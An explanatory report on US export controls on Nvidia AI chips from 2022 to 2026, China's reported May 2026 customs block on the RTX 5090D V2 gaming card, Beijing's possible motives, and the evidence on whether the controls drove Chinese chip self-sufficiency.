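# US Export Controls and the US Lead in AI: The Debate Around China's May 2026 Ban on an Nvidia Chip

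## What do US chip export controls restrict, and how had they changed by May 2026?

US export controls on AI chips are federal rules that either ban sales of the most powerful AI processors to China and some other countries or require a government licence for them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. It issued the first broad set in October 2022 and has revised them several times since, sometimes to close gaps and sometimes to let sales resume. When the rules tightened, Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for these chips, usually responded with a downgraded version that it could still sell to Chinese customers under the new limits.

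On 15 May 2026 China reportedly began to block imports of one such product, a graphics card called the RTX 5090D V2. The ban intensified long-running arguments over whether US restrictions had pushed China to stop buying American AI chips and whether the US lead in AI was secure. Both arguments are hard to follow without the details of the rules, because at any given time the US government was blocking exports of some Nvidia chips to China, licensing others and leaving the rest unrestricted.

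### What an AI chip does and who makes it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and running it is mostly multiplication and addition. An ordinary processor does a few calculations at a time, very fast, while an AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), does many thousands at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw video-game images, which takes the same kind of arithmetic, so a gaming card can fall under rules aimed at supercomputers.

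Training builds a model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to fit enormous amounts of data. By 2023 the largest training runs took more than 10^25 operations. A single Nvidia H100, the company's leading data-centre chip at the time, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so it would need 10^10 seconds, or about three centuries, running continuously. Ten thousand of them could in principle finish in under two weeks. Developers therefore split the job across many chips, which have to exchange results constantly, so the speed of the links between chips matters as well as the speed of each chip. Nvidia's *GTC2025 Highlights* (2025) advertises networking equipment that can connect "hundreds of thousands of GPUs".

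Inference, which means running a finished model for its users, has different hardware needs from training. One answer takes little computing, but a popular service produces answers for millions of people, and the chip must read parameters from memory for every word. A chip with modest computing power and very fast memory can therefore be good at inference but poor at training.

Nvidia designs its chips but relies on other companies, chiefly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), to make them. SK Hynix, a Korean company, supplies it with high-bandwidth memory (Fortune, 2025), which is stacked in layers beside the processor so that the processor can read data faster. TSMC relies on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. An American-branded chip can therefore go from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Shenzhen without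 entering the United States.

### How a US rule binds a foreign factory

Ordinary export law would miss that shipment. The foreign direct product rule catches it by looking at the tools that went into the chip. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip made abroad comes under US jurisdiction when three conditions hold together:

1. Its performance reaches the limits that BIS has set.
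2. It is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is.
3. The seller knows that the chip is going to China, or into a computer that is going there.

Advanced chip factories everywhere use American design software and American machines, so the second condition covers nearly all of them. TSMC therefore needs a US licence to send a qualifying chip from Taiwan to China, even though no part of the transaction happens in the United States.

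The 2022 rule also requires a Chinese company that designs an advanced chip with American software to get a US licence before sending the design to a manufacturer outside China. For 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, the US register of foreign parties subject to special licensing, BIS widened the range of foreign-made goods that require a licence. The 28 include the National University of Defense Technology, whose supercomputers US officials believed were used in nuclear weapons work, and commercial AI companies such as SenseTime and iFlytek. BIS explained that many supercomputer parts that rely on US technology are made outside the United States, where conventional controls would have had little effect.

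### From the first rule to the H200

The main steps up to May 2026 were these:

| Date | US action | Nvidia chips affected | Nvidia's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2022 | Licence notices, then the first BIS rule | A100, H100 | A800 and H800, with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | New limits on processing power and its density | A800, H800, L4, L40, L40S, RTX 4090 | H20 for data centres, RTX 4090D for gamers |
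| January to May 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, withdrawn before companies had to comply | Data-centre chips worldwide, including the H200 | No new chip |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | H20 | Charge of $4.5 billion |
| July to August 2025 | Reversal, then H20 licences | H20 | About $60 million of licensed sales |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | H200 | Licences from February 2026, no revenue by 20 May |

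#### October 2022: the purpose and the first limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the controls by saying that China's government might use the computing power for nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, faster military decision-making and the surveillance of citizens. BIS also said that China's policy of merging civilian and military research made it hard to tell harmless customers from dangerous ones, which was a reason to restrict the chips themselves as well as particular buyers. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) explains that BIS wanted to make it harder for China to produce advanced chips with military uses as well as to buy them. The same rule therefore restricted chipmaking equipment and the help that Americans could give to advanced Chinese factories.

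BIS set a performance limit of 4,800 for chips, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip reaches that limit with 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or with 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The limit applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

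Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, just over the limit, and the chip's links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. It met both conditions, so Nvidia could no longer sell it freely. The company then made the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but slower links, at 400 gigabytes a second. The A800 met only one of the two conditions, so it needed no licence under the new chip limits. Nvidia adapted the newer and much faster H100 in the same way to make the H800. Nvidia had a short head start on this work because the government had sent notices to it and its American rival AMD in late August, as Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* records.

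A seller could apply for a licence to export a chip over the limit, but BIS started from a presumption of denial, which for most applicants amounted to a ban.

#### October 2023: closing the gap

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that chips below the first limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test, which had kept the A800 and H800 outside the controls. It kept the processing test, now based on a figure called total processing performance (TPP), and added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density test was meant to stop buyers from getting around the TPP limit by combining many small chips that were each below it.

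The strictest controls now applied to data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second band covered chips below these thresholds that a well-funded buyer could still use for large-scale training. These chips had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Sellers could use a licence exception for this band, but had to notify BIS before shipping to China.

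In response, Nvidia designed the H20, a data-centre chip, to fall just below these limits. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. Its density is about 2.9, roughly 9% below the 3.2 threshold. The limits did not cover memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 more and faster memory than the H100, according to *Market Opens for Nvidia and AMD GPUs*. This made the H20 weak for training but suited to inference, as Verdict (2025) also described.

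BIS exempted gaming cards and other chips not designed or marketed for data centres, provided their TPP is under 4,800. The RTX 4090, then Nvidia's fastest gaming card, exceeded that limit and needed a licence. Nvidia replaced it in China with the slightly slower RTX 4090D, the first in a line of weakened gaming cards that includes the RTX 5090D V2.

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. Applications for most of the added countries had a presumption of approval. The rule only asked for comments on renting computing power over the internet. In May 2026 Congress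 was still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which could bar cloud services to Chinese-owned companies, as Nvidia told its investors.

In December 2024 the agency expanded the foreign direct product rules again and placed export controls on high-bandwidth memory, which China needs to make its own AI chips.

#### 2025: a worldwide rule that never took hold

The Biden administration's last major step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with some exceptions, whereas earlier rules had named countries of concern. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) also describes a revised approval scheme for trusted data centres and the first controls on the weights (trained parameters) of the most advanced closed models. Close allies could buy chips fairly freely.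 Most other countries were in a middle tier, where buyers without special approval faced a cap of 50,000 GPUs per country, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Export Controls*. A government could double its country's cap through an agreement with Washington.

The Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) called it a burden on American innovation and an insult to dozens of countries it had downgraded to "second-tier status". The agency told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised a replacement. In its quarterly report of 20 May 2026, Nvidia still described the replacement's scope and timing as uncertain.

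The withdrawal left the controls on China in place, because they rested on the earlier rules. On the same day, BIS warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, and about letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese models.

#### 2025: the H20 stopped and released

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, along with any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip reads its memory), its link speed or a combination of the two. Memory bandwidth had been the H20's strong point, which the rules now covered. According to Nvidia's filing, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*, the government said it was worried that Chinese buyers might put H20s into a supercomputer. AMD's comparable chip, the MI308, also needed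 a licence.

The US government made this change by letter to Nvidia, without publishing new limits in the Federal Register. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the notice arrived and could not ship another $2.5 billion, according to Nvidia (2025). It first told investors to expect a $5.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, Fortune (2025) reported, but the final charge was $4.5 billion.

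In July the administration reversed itself as part of a trade truce with China, and it began granting licences in August. Officials said they expected the government to receive 15% or more of the revenue, but they never published a regulation requiring this. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, from its February 2026 annual report, puts licensed H20 sales at only about $60 million, a little over 1% of what the company had sold in the weeks before the April notice.

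#### The H200 decision and its conditions

On 8 December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. The offer also covered AMD's MI325X, as JD Supra reports. This went much further than the H20 reversal because the H200 is a full-strength data-centre chip, one generation behind Nvidia's newest. It has faster memory than the H100, which Washington barred in 2022, and the same processing power. Its TPP of about 15,800 is more than six times that of the H20.

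The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on 15 January. The H200 still needs a licence because the old limits stayed in place. But the bureau replaced the presumption of denial with a case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is below both thresholds. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes a second, so it remains subject to the presumption of denial.

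An exporter has to meet a long list of conditions to qualify:

- **Volume.** Total exports of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers for use in the United States, measured by processing power.
- **American supply.** Exports may not delay US orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve US customers with similar or better chips.
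- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check samples from every shipment, on US territory, to confirm the chip's specifications.
- **Military use.** The buyer and its remote users may not be military or intelligence bodies, and the chips may not serve nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons work.
- **Remote access.** The buyer must screen those who rent time on the chips, and the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users in China and seven other countries. A cloud provider needs disclosure or BIS approval before it passes on model weights trained on the chips.

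The testing condition also lets the United States collect a tariff on chips made abroad. The new policy applies only to exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes denial for chips that go to China from anywhere else. A chip made in Taiwan must therefore enter the United States for inspection, and it incurs a 25% tariff on entry. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the administration raised tariffs in parallel on chips defined by the same performance thresholds. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the promised fee took the form of an import duty.

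Officials defended the change in different terms than in 2022. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that Trump spoke of jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The Federal Register text still gave national security as the reason but tied it to American leadership in AI. The volume condition fits that aim because it lets China have good chips only as long as the United States has more of them.

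The US granted the first H200 licences in February 2026, for small quantities and named Chinese customers. Nvidia said that by 20 May they had produced no revenue, and that it did not know whether China would let the chips in. It considered itself shut out of China's data-centre market because it could not offer a competitive product that both governments would approve. It could still ship gaming and workstation cards below the limits without a licence, including the RTX 5090D V2.

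## What did China block, and why?

The RTX 5090D V2 is a gaming card, much less powerful than the data-centre chips at the centre of the export-control debate. China's reported decision to block it mattered because Chinese AI developers had also been buying it, and because Beijing was already rejecting better Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell.

### The card and its buyers

Nvidia launched its top gaming card, the RTX 5090, in January 2025, with a weaker version for China, the RTX 5090D. The Chinese version did AI arithmetic more slowly but had the same memory. The limits that stopped the H20 in April 2025 also covered memory bandwidth. Trade reports put the new ceiling at 1,400 gigabytes a second, which the RTX 5090D exceeded at about 1,790.

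Nvidia responded by narrowing the connection between processor and memory by a quarter, which cut the bandwidth to about 1,340 gigabytes a second. It also reduced the memory from 32 gigabytes to 24. The new card, the V2, went on sale in China in August 2025. According to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #GDDR7*, it kept the RTX 5090's 21,760 processing cores and 575-watt power draw.

The V2's smaller memory matters more for AI than for games. Asia Times cites a Chinese columnist who found the two cards much alike in games at 4K resolution, with the V2 becoming unstable only at 8K or in very large 3D scenes. An AI model, however, runs well only if its parameters fit on the card. A model with 28 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits in 32 gigabytes but not in 24.

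Nvidia marketed the V2 to gamers and 3D animators, but Chinese AI developers and research labs also bought it because it uses Blackwell, the chip design behind Nvidia's newest data-centre products, which they could not legally buy. Zakomoldina's *China blacklisted another Nvidia gaming chip during Huang's visit* summarises a Financial Times report that they used the card to train small language models and run inference. Mujtaba's *China Slams the Door on NVIDIA’s RTX 5090 D v2* notes that some AI companies were reportedly refitting it with 48 gigabytes of memory.

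Observers disagree about how useful the RTX 5090D V2 was for AI work. The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports* describes buyers installing the card in racks for training and inference. The graphics-industry analyst Jon Peddie considers it unsuitable for serious AI work (*Second best not good enough, says China*). Much of the disagreement is about scale. Gaming cards lack the fast direct links of data-centre chips, so they are poorly suited to training a large model, but a few of them can run a small one.

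Chinese buyers could still import the next card down, the RTX 5080, which neither government restricted. It has 16 gigabytes of memory. According to media reports cited by Asia Times, the full RTX 5090 is 30% to 68% faster.

### How the ban became known

According to Trivium China's *Beijing reportedly bans imports of some gaming chips* (2026), the Financial Times reported on 19 May 2026 that officials had added the card to a list of goods that customs checkpoints must refuse on 15 May. The newspaper based its report on a copy of a customs document and two sources with knowledge of the matter. The H20 and the H200 were already on the list.

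Industry sources gave a similar account to HKEPC, a Hong Kong hardware site that Peddie credits with the first report of the ban. They said Chinese customs had told board manufacturers and logistics companies that the card would not get import permits. The manufacturers did not know why, and Peddie writes that Nvidia had no advance warning.

The Chinese government published nothing about the measure. The Next Web found no formal customs notice or stated legal basis, so outsiders could not tell whether the measure was based on national security, competition law or purchasing policy. Neither Chinese customs nor Nvidia responded to the Financial Times. Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade restrictions, lists the measure as in force, but its entry, *Government reportedly restricts the import of Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 gaming chips* (2026), relies on the press reports, so it does not independently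 confirm them.

One company, the Chinese card maker Colorful, disputed the story in early June, when it exhibited a new version of the V2 at Computex, a trade fair in Taiwan. Mujtaba (2026) reports in *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2* that the company said no such decision had been made and that it was still making and selling the card. Colorful had a commercial reason to reassure customers, and it could have been using chips imported before 15 May. But it spoke on the record three weeks after the ban supposedly began, whereas the Financial Times relied on anonymous sources and a document that the public has not seen.

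Customs probably issued an instruction, since a newspaper with a document and a trade site with industry contacts both described one. Colorful's statement leaves more doubt about how strictly officials enforced it.

### Earlier Chinese blocks

By May 2026 Chinese authorities had spent most of a year discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips, mostly through instructions that they did not publish.

The closest precedent, in September 2025, involved the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip that Nvidia had also designed to stay within US limits. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, told companies including Alibaba to stop testing the chip and cancel their orders. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) attributes this to people who asked for anonymity because the decision was not public. Several companies had planned to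 buy tens of thousands of the chips. The order came days after Chinese regulators found that Nvidia had violated antitrust law (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges*).

In November 2025 Reuters reported a directive that all new state-funded data centres must use Chinese chips. Private companies received separate instructions, so *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, overstates the directive by treating it as a ban on American chips. The article also describes energy subsidies of up to 50% for companies that bought domestic chips, which use more electricity for the same work.

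On 14 January 2026, a day before the new US licensing policy took effect, the German broadcaster DW cited sources who said Chinese customs officers were now also keeping Nvidia's H200 chip out of the country (*消息人士：中国海关不允许英伟达H200芯片入境*, 2026). Officials left room for approvals in special cases.

The September order went to particular technology companies, which could still buy other Nvidia products. A customs block applies to every importer, so the May 2026 ban also affected gamers and animators, whom the earlier measures had not affected.

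### Why no H200 had reached China by mid-May

An H200 sale needed permission from both governments. By the Beijing summit in mid-May, the US had mostly given its permission. It had approved Lenovo and Foxconn as distributors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*. The US Commerce Department had also cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Hunnicutt (2026) reported for Reuters that Nvidia had not made any deliveries.

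The obstacle was on the Chinese side. Some Chinese companies placed orders earlier in the year but later told Nvidia they could not go through with them. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in April that Beijing was blocking the imports to steer investment towards domestic chipmakers such as Huawei. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, from the think tank CSIS, also attributes the lack of shipments to Chinese restrictions on purchases.

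The American conditions on testing, volume and remote users, together with the 25% tariff, gave Chinese officials further reasons for caution. The Chinese government suspected that American chips contained hidden access points, so it was unlikely to welcome having them tested in a US laboratory on their way to China.

These terms helped the Trump administration defend the sales at home, where many Republicans in Congress opposed them. They also made the H200 more expensive in China and gave Washington a say in who used it there. But no Chinese official has publicly cited the terms as the reason for refusing the chip, and Beijing had turned away the RTX Pro 6000D, which carried no such conditions.

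Estimates of what the deadlock cost Nvidia vary widely. Analysts cited by Tom's Hardware expected a working arrangement to bring in $3.5 billion to $4 billion a year, while those cited by Asia Times put the potential at more than $14 billion. The deadlock outlasted the summit. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported in November that the company had stopped selling AI chips to China.

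### What officials said around the summit

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May to meet the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was not on the original guest list, partly because his presence might have drawn attention to the disputed chip sales. Trump called him after seeing reports of his absence, and Huang boarded the presidential plane in Alaska, according to Semafor. His late addition to the trip raised hopes of an agreement on the H200.

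Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did little to encourage those hopes. When a CNBC interviewer asked him on 14 May about the report that Washington had cleared ten Chinese buyers, he said it was "news to me" and a matter for the Commerce Department. According to CNBC's transcript (2026), he also called the United States "the undisputed leader in the world" in AI and China "substantially behind us". He argued that China was willing to discuss AI safety with the United States only because the Americans were ahead.

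US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Bloomberg TV on 15 May that "we did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting." He called the H200 a "sovereign decision" for China, as Hunnicutt reports, and suggested that Chinese officials sometimes saw American technology as a threat to their country's growth.

Trump told reporters the same day that China had not approved the H200 because "they want to try and develop their own". He first said the issue "didn't come up" in the talks, according to Fudan University, but Tom's Hardware reports him as saying that it had come up and that "something could happen". Greer's denial concerned export controls, so it does not rule out a conversation about Chinese purchases.

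Chinese officials said much less about chips, and nothing in public about the RTX 5090D V2. Before the summit, they complained mainly about controls on chipmaking equipment. China's Ministry of Commerce spent those days attacking the MATCH Act, a US bill that would tighten controls on exports of this equipment and press the Netherlands and Japan to do the same, according to The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing*. After the summit, the Chinese government announced a dialogue with the United States on AI. CSIS found that neither government's official summary of the talks mentioned the wider technology rivalry.

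The best-known explanation for the policy is that China wants to develop its own chips. That explanation came from American officials, who had an interest in it because it put the blame for Nvidia's lost sales on Beijing.

### Possible motives

#### Protecting Chinese chipmakers

China's conduct supports the American explanation. The state-funded data centres had to use Chinese chips, and the energy subsidies made those chips cheaper to run. The September order stopped a large batch of Nvidia purchases that might have taken sales from domestic suppliers or delayed the switch to them. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) describes Beijing as determined to become self-reliant wherever a domestic alternative exists, even an inferior one.

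China kept the H200 out even though the chip would have eased its AI companies' shortage of computing power. Many of these companies had rationed access to their models in the months before the summit, as Hunnicutt reports. Domestic factories were struggling to raise output. Beijing was evidently willing to accept a short-term shortage to build up its own industry.

This motive explains the ban on the RTX 5090D V2 less well. A Chinese board manufacturer told HKEPC that Nvidia had already locked the card's AI performance, so banning it would not help Chinese AI chips. Peddie agrees and calls the ban "strategically incoherent". But AI developers were buying the card despite the lock, and a columnist quoted by Asia Times saw the ban as closing a back channel to Blackwell computing power.

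China reportedly blocked the card with 24 gigabytes of memory but not the RTX 5080, which has 16 and is less useful for AI. This suggests that the government was concerned about AI use. If it had wanted to protect Chinese makers of gaming cards, such as Lisuan and Moore Threads, it would have had good reason to block the RTX 5080 too, since that card competes more directly with theirs.

#### Security and dependence

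Security concerns about Nvidia are a weak explanation for the May 2026 ban, because customs still let in the RTX 5080, an Nvidia chip of the same generation as the banned one. China's Cyberspace Administration had raised such concerns in 2025, when it called some American graphics processors a security risk and asked whether they contained backdoors, meaning hidden ways for the US government to gain access (GamersNexus, *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET*, 2025). Those concerns could apply to the H20 and H200, which would sit in data centres handling sensitive information.

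There is better evidence that China feared dependence on American chips. Hunnicutt writes that Chinese policymakers regard this reliance as a weakness in their supply chain. They had seen the risk with the H20, whose sale Washington stopped by letter in April 2025 before reversing itself three months later. A company that builds its data centres around Nvidia chips could lose its supply if Washington sent another such letter. Fear of dependence leads to the same policy as a wish to protect domestic chipmakers, and the available evidence does not distinguish between the two motives.

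#### Bargaining leverage

Beijing may also have been holding back purchases to get something in return, which is how some analysts read the January block on the H200, according to DW. The exceptions for special cases fit that reading, since they let officials relax the policy without announcing a reversal. Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town* suggests that the timing of the May 2026 ban may have been a signal that China did not need weakened American chips.

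But China made no public demand for lifting the ban, which came at the end of the summit, too late to influence the talks. If Greer's account is right, Chinese negotiators did not use the meeting to seek looser chip controls either. Trivium China concluded that easing those controls was no longer a top priority for Beijing. The Commerce Ministry's attacks on the MATCH Act suggest another possible aim, which is to keep access to the foreign machines that Chinese factories need to make their own chips. However, nothing on the public record connects that dispute to the gaming card.

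#### Objection to a downgraded product

The manufacturer cited by HKEPC offered a simpler theory. Customs had given it no reason for the block, but it guessed that the government found the card insulting and did not want a deliberately weakened product on the Chinese market. Peddie also mentions national dignity and consumer protection as possible reasons, since Nvidia was charging flagship prices for a reduced card. These motives would explain why customs blocked the V2 but not the RTX 5080, which Nvidia sells in the same form worldwide. They do not explain the block on the H200, which Nvidia had not weakened for China.

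## Did US restrictions teach Beijing to stop buying American chips?

American officials said China blocked American chips to protect its own chipmakers. Many critics of US policy agree but blame Washington for provoking the protectionism. Jordamøn gave one of the bluntest versions of this argument in *Two Can Play at That Game* (2026), writing that Washington had spent more than three years "teaching Beijing not to buy American AI". The article appeared in AI Central, a Substack newsletter, on 7 May 2026 and responded to China's refusal of the H200. China reportedly blocked the RTX 5090D V2 eight days later.

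### The case against Washington

Jordamøn starts from the controls' premise that restricting China's access to advanced hardware would restrict its AI, then traces US policy from the first limits in October 2022, through the AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal, to the H200 decision. By March 2026 Congress was also considering the Chip Security Act, a bill to put tracking technology into exported chips. Jordamøn argues that Chinese planners concluded from this history that Washington could cut off American chips, restore them and cut them off again for political reasons, and that no supply chain could cope with that.

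Beijing therefore funded substitutes. Jordamøn cites China's third national semiconductor fund, launched in May 2024 with $47.5 billion. In January 2026 SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, moved to buy full control of its Beijing subsidiary for $5.8 billion. Shanghai and other cities had begun to require state-owned data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese suppliers. On this account, the Chinese government had committed to replacing chips like the H200 before the US offered it.

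Nvidia told investors on 20 May that its licensed H200 sales had produced no revenue, which supports the part of the argument about that chip. The dates fit the rest less well. The withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule changed nothing for buyers in China. Washington's first reversal on a chip was over the H20, which it blocked in April 2025 and allowed again in July, about a year after the $47.5 billion fund was launched. Chinese buyers already had reason to distrust the supply, because Washington had allowed the A800 in 2022 and banned it in 2023. But every change before the fund's launch had tightened the restrictions, so the fund cannot have been a response to reversals, though it may have been a response to tightening. The SMIC deal changed who owned a group of factories without adding to what they could make.

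Within a week of the May ban, Jensen Huang told CNBC that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei. According to eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that US export controls had pushed Chinese AI companies towards domestic suppliers, and he advised investors to expect nothing from China. He put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market before the controls at about 95% in an Associated Press interview reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026).

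Huang has a large commercial interest in this account. He has valued China's AI chip market at $50 billion, and if US policy made Nvidia lose that market, changing the policy might win some of it back. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* reported on 2 December that he was still making a similar case, warning that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market. His admission that Nvidia had lost its position is believable, because it was unwelcome news for his shareholders and matched the company's accounts. But his explanation of the loss needs independent support. It leaves out Beijing's role, even though Chinese customs officers were turning away the H200 when he spoke.

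The general claim predates the stop-and-start policy of 2025. In June 2023, The China Project's *U.S. semiconductor export controls might actually give China the edge* (2023) suggested that the controls could push backward Chinese factories to innovate. Kumar (2025), a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, wrote in the Fortune opinion article *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* that the controls had made chips a matter of national pride and set off a wave of Chinese investment. Kumar doubted that American companies would regain their market share even if Washington dropped the controls.

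People who say the controls backfired may mean that the controls started China's drive for self-sufficiency, sped it up, or gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could not otherwise have won. The evidence differs for each claim.

### Did the controls start China's drive?

They did not. China's government had been pressing its companies to buy Chinese chips for decades, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Its most ambitious programme began in 2014 and 2015, when it started putting public money into chip companies and their suppliers on a new scale. The programme was part of Made in China 2025, a plan to produce more advanced goods at home, and its target was for Chinese factories to supply 70% of the chips China used by the end of 2025. CSIS puts public spending on the effort so far at about $150 billion, almost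 three times the $52.7 billion in the main US chip subsidy law of 2022.

AI chips were part of this effort before Washington restricted their sale. Huawei announced its first Ascend processors in October 2018, four years before the first BIS rule on AI chip sales.

Patent data also suggest an early turn away from American technology. Han, Jiang and Mei found that Chinese innovation's dependence on US technology rose through most of the 2000s, peaked around 2009 and then declined.

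US restrictions also began before 2022. Washington tightened controls on goods with military uses in 2007 and put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, and these measures may well have strengthened the case for self-sufficiency inside the Chinese government. But China's programme of 2014 and 2015 came years before the action against Huawei, and its planners had ordinary economic reasons for wanting a chip industry.

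Chinese factories supplied only about 30% of the country's chips in 2025, against the programme's target of 70%. The figure covers chips of every kind, most of them much simpler than AI processors, but it shows that money and official pressure had not been enough to reach the target.

### Did the controls speed it up?

The clearest sign of acceleration is in chipmaking equipment. Before the controls tightened, Chinese equipment makers had only 10% to 15% of their home market, and that share had barely grown by 2021 despite years of state support. CSIS reports that it rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025, above the official target of 30%. In etching and thin-film deposition, two of the main steps in making a chip, their share reached 40%.

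Chinese factories had lost some of their foreign supply by then. *Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China*, from the Korean government research institute KIEP, links the October 2022 rules to a 32.5% fall in China's imports of chipmaking equipment. Korean exports dropped substantially while Dutch exports rose, so some Chinese buyers switched to another foreign supplier before turning to a Chinese one.

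CSIS attributes the shift towards domestic products to the controls, but its analysis has no comparison group and it concedes that comprehensive data do not exist. CSIS also describes a 9.8% fall in Chinese chip output in 2022 as following the controls, but the October rules were in force for less than three months of that year, so they cannot explain most of the fall.

Chinese investment in AI hardware would have increased after 2022 under almost any US policy. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first BIS rule, and companies everywhere began to buy far more AI chips.

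### How Chinese firms responded to earlier controls

Economists can better estimate the effect of an export control when it affects some Chinese firms but not similar ones. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines such a case, the US "China Rule" of 2007. The rule required American exporters to obtain a licence for certain goods if they knew, or should have known, that the goods would go to military uses in China. BIS's draft covered 77 product categories, but after a review the agency dropped 18 and controlled the other 59.

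Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the controlled products before 2007 with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. They followed both groups to 2013. The estimated effect is:

(change among importers of controlled products) − (change among importers of dropped products)

Anything that affected both groups equally, such as China's rapid growth, cancels out. The remaining difference is the effect of the rule, provided the two groups would otherwise have developed in the same way.

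The rule cut the value of the affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States by 89.5%. Their imports of the same goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. The firms then spent 49.1% more on research and development and applied for 41.3% more patents. Private companies accounted for most of the response.

The effect on Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods was a 361% rise in their patent applications in the restricted technologies. But that was only 0.07 more applications per supplier a year, which implies a starting level of about 0.02. The researchers also had to identify the suppliers from tax invoices that begin in 2014, seven years after the rule, so a supplier that tried to replace American goods and failed before then would not appear in the data.

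The main results mostly hold under other methods, though less precisely. When Liu and colleagues matched firms more closely on their earlier size, growth and research, patents still increased, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. They also found an increase in patents that the Chinese authorities went on to grant, which should exclude copies of foreign inventions. They leave open whether the extra research made the firms more productive. The affected firms' sales fell by 3.4%.

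World Bank economists found nearly the opposite result for a different control, the Entity List. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) compared 182 Chinese firms that Washington had placed on the list with similar unlisted firms, and found that listing reduced both the number and the quality of the listed firms' patents. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors.

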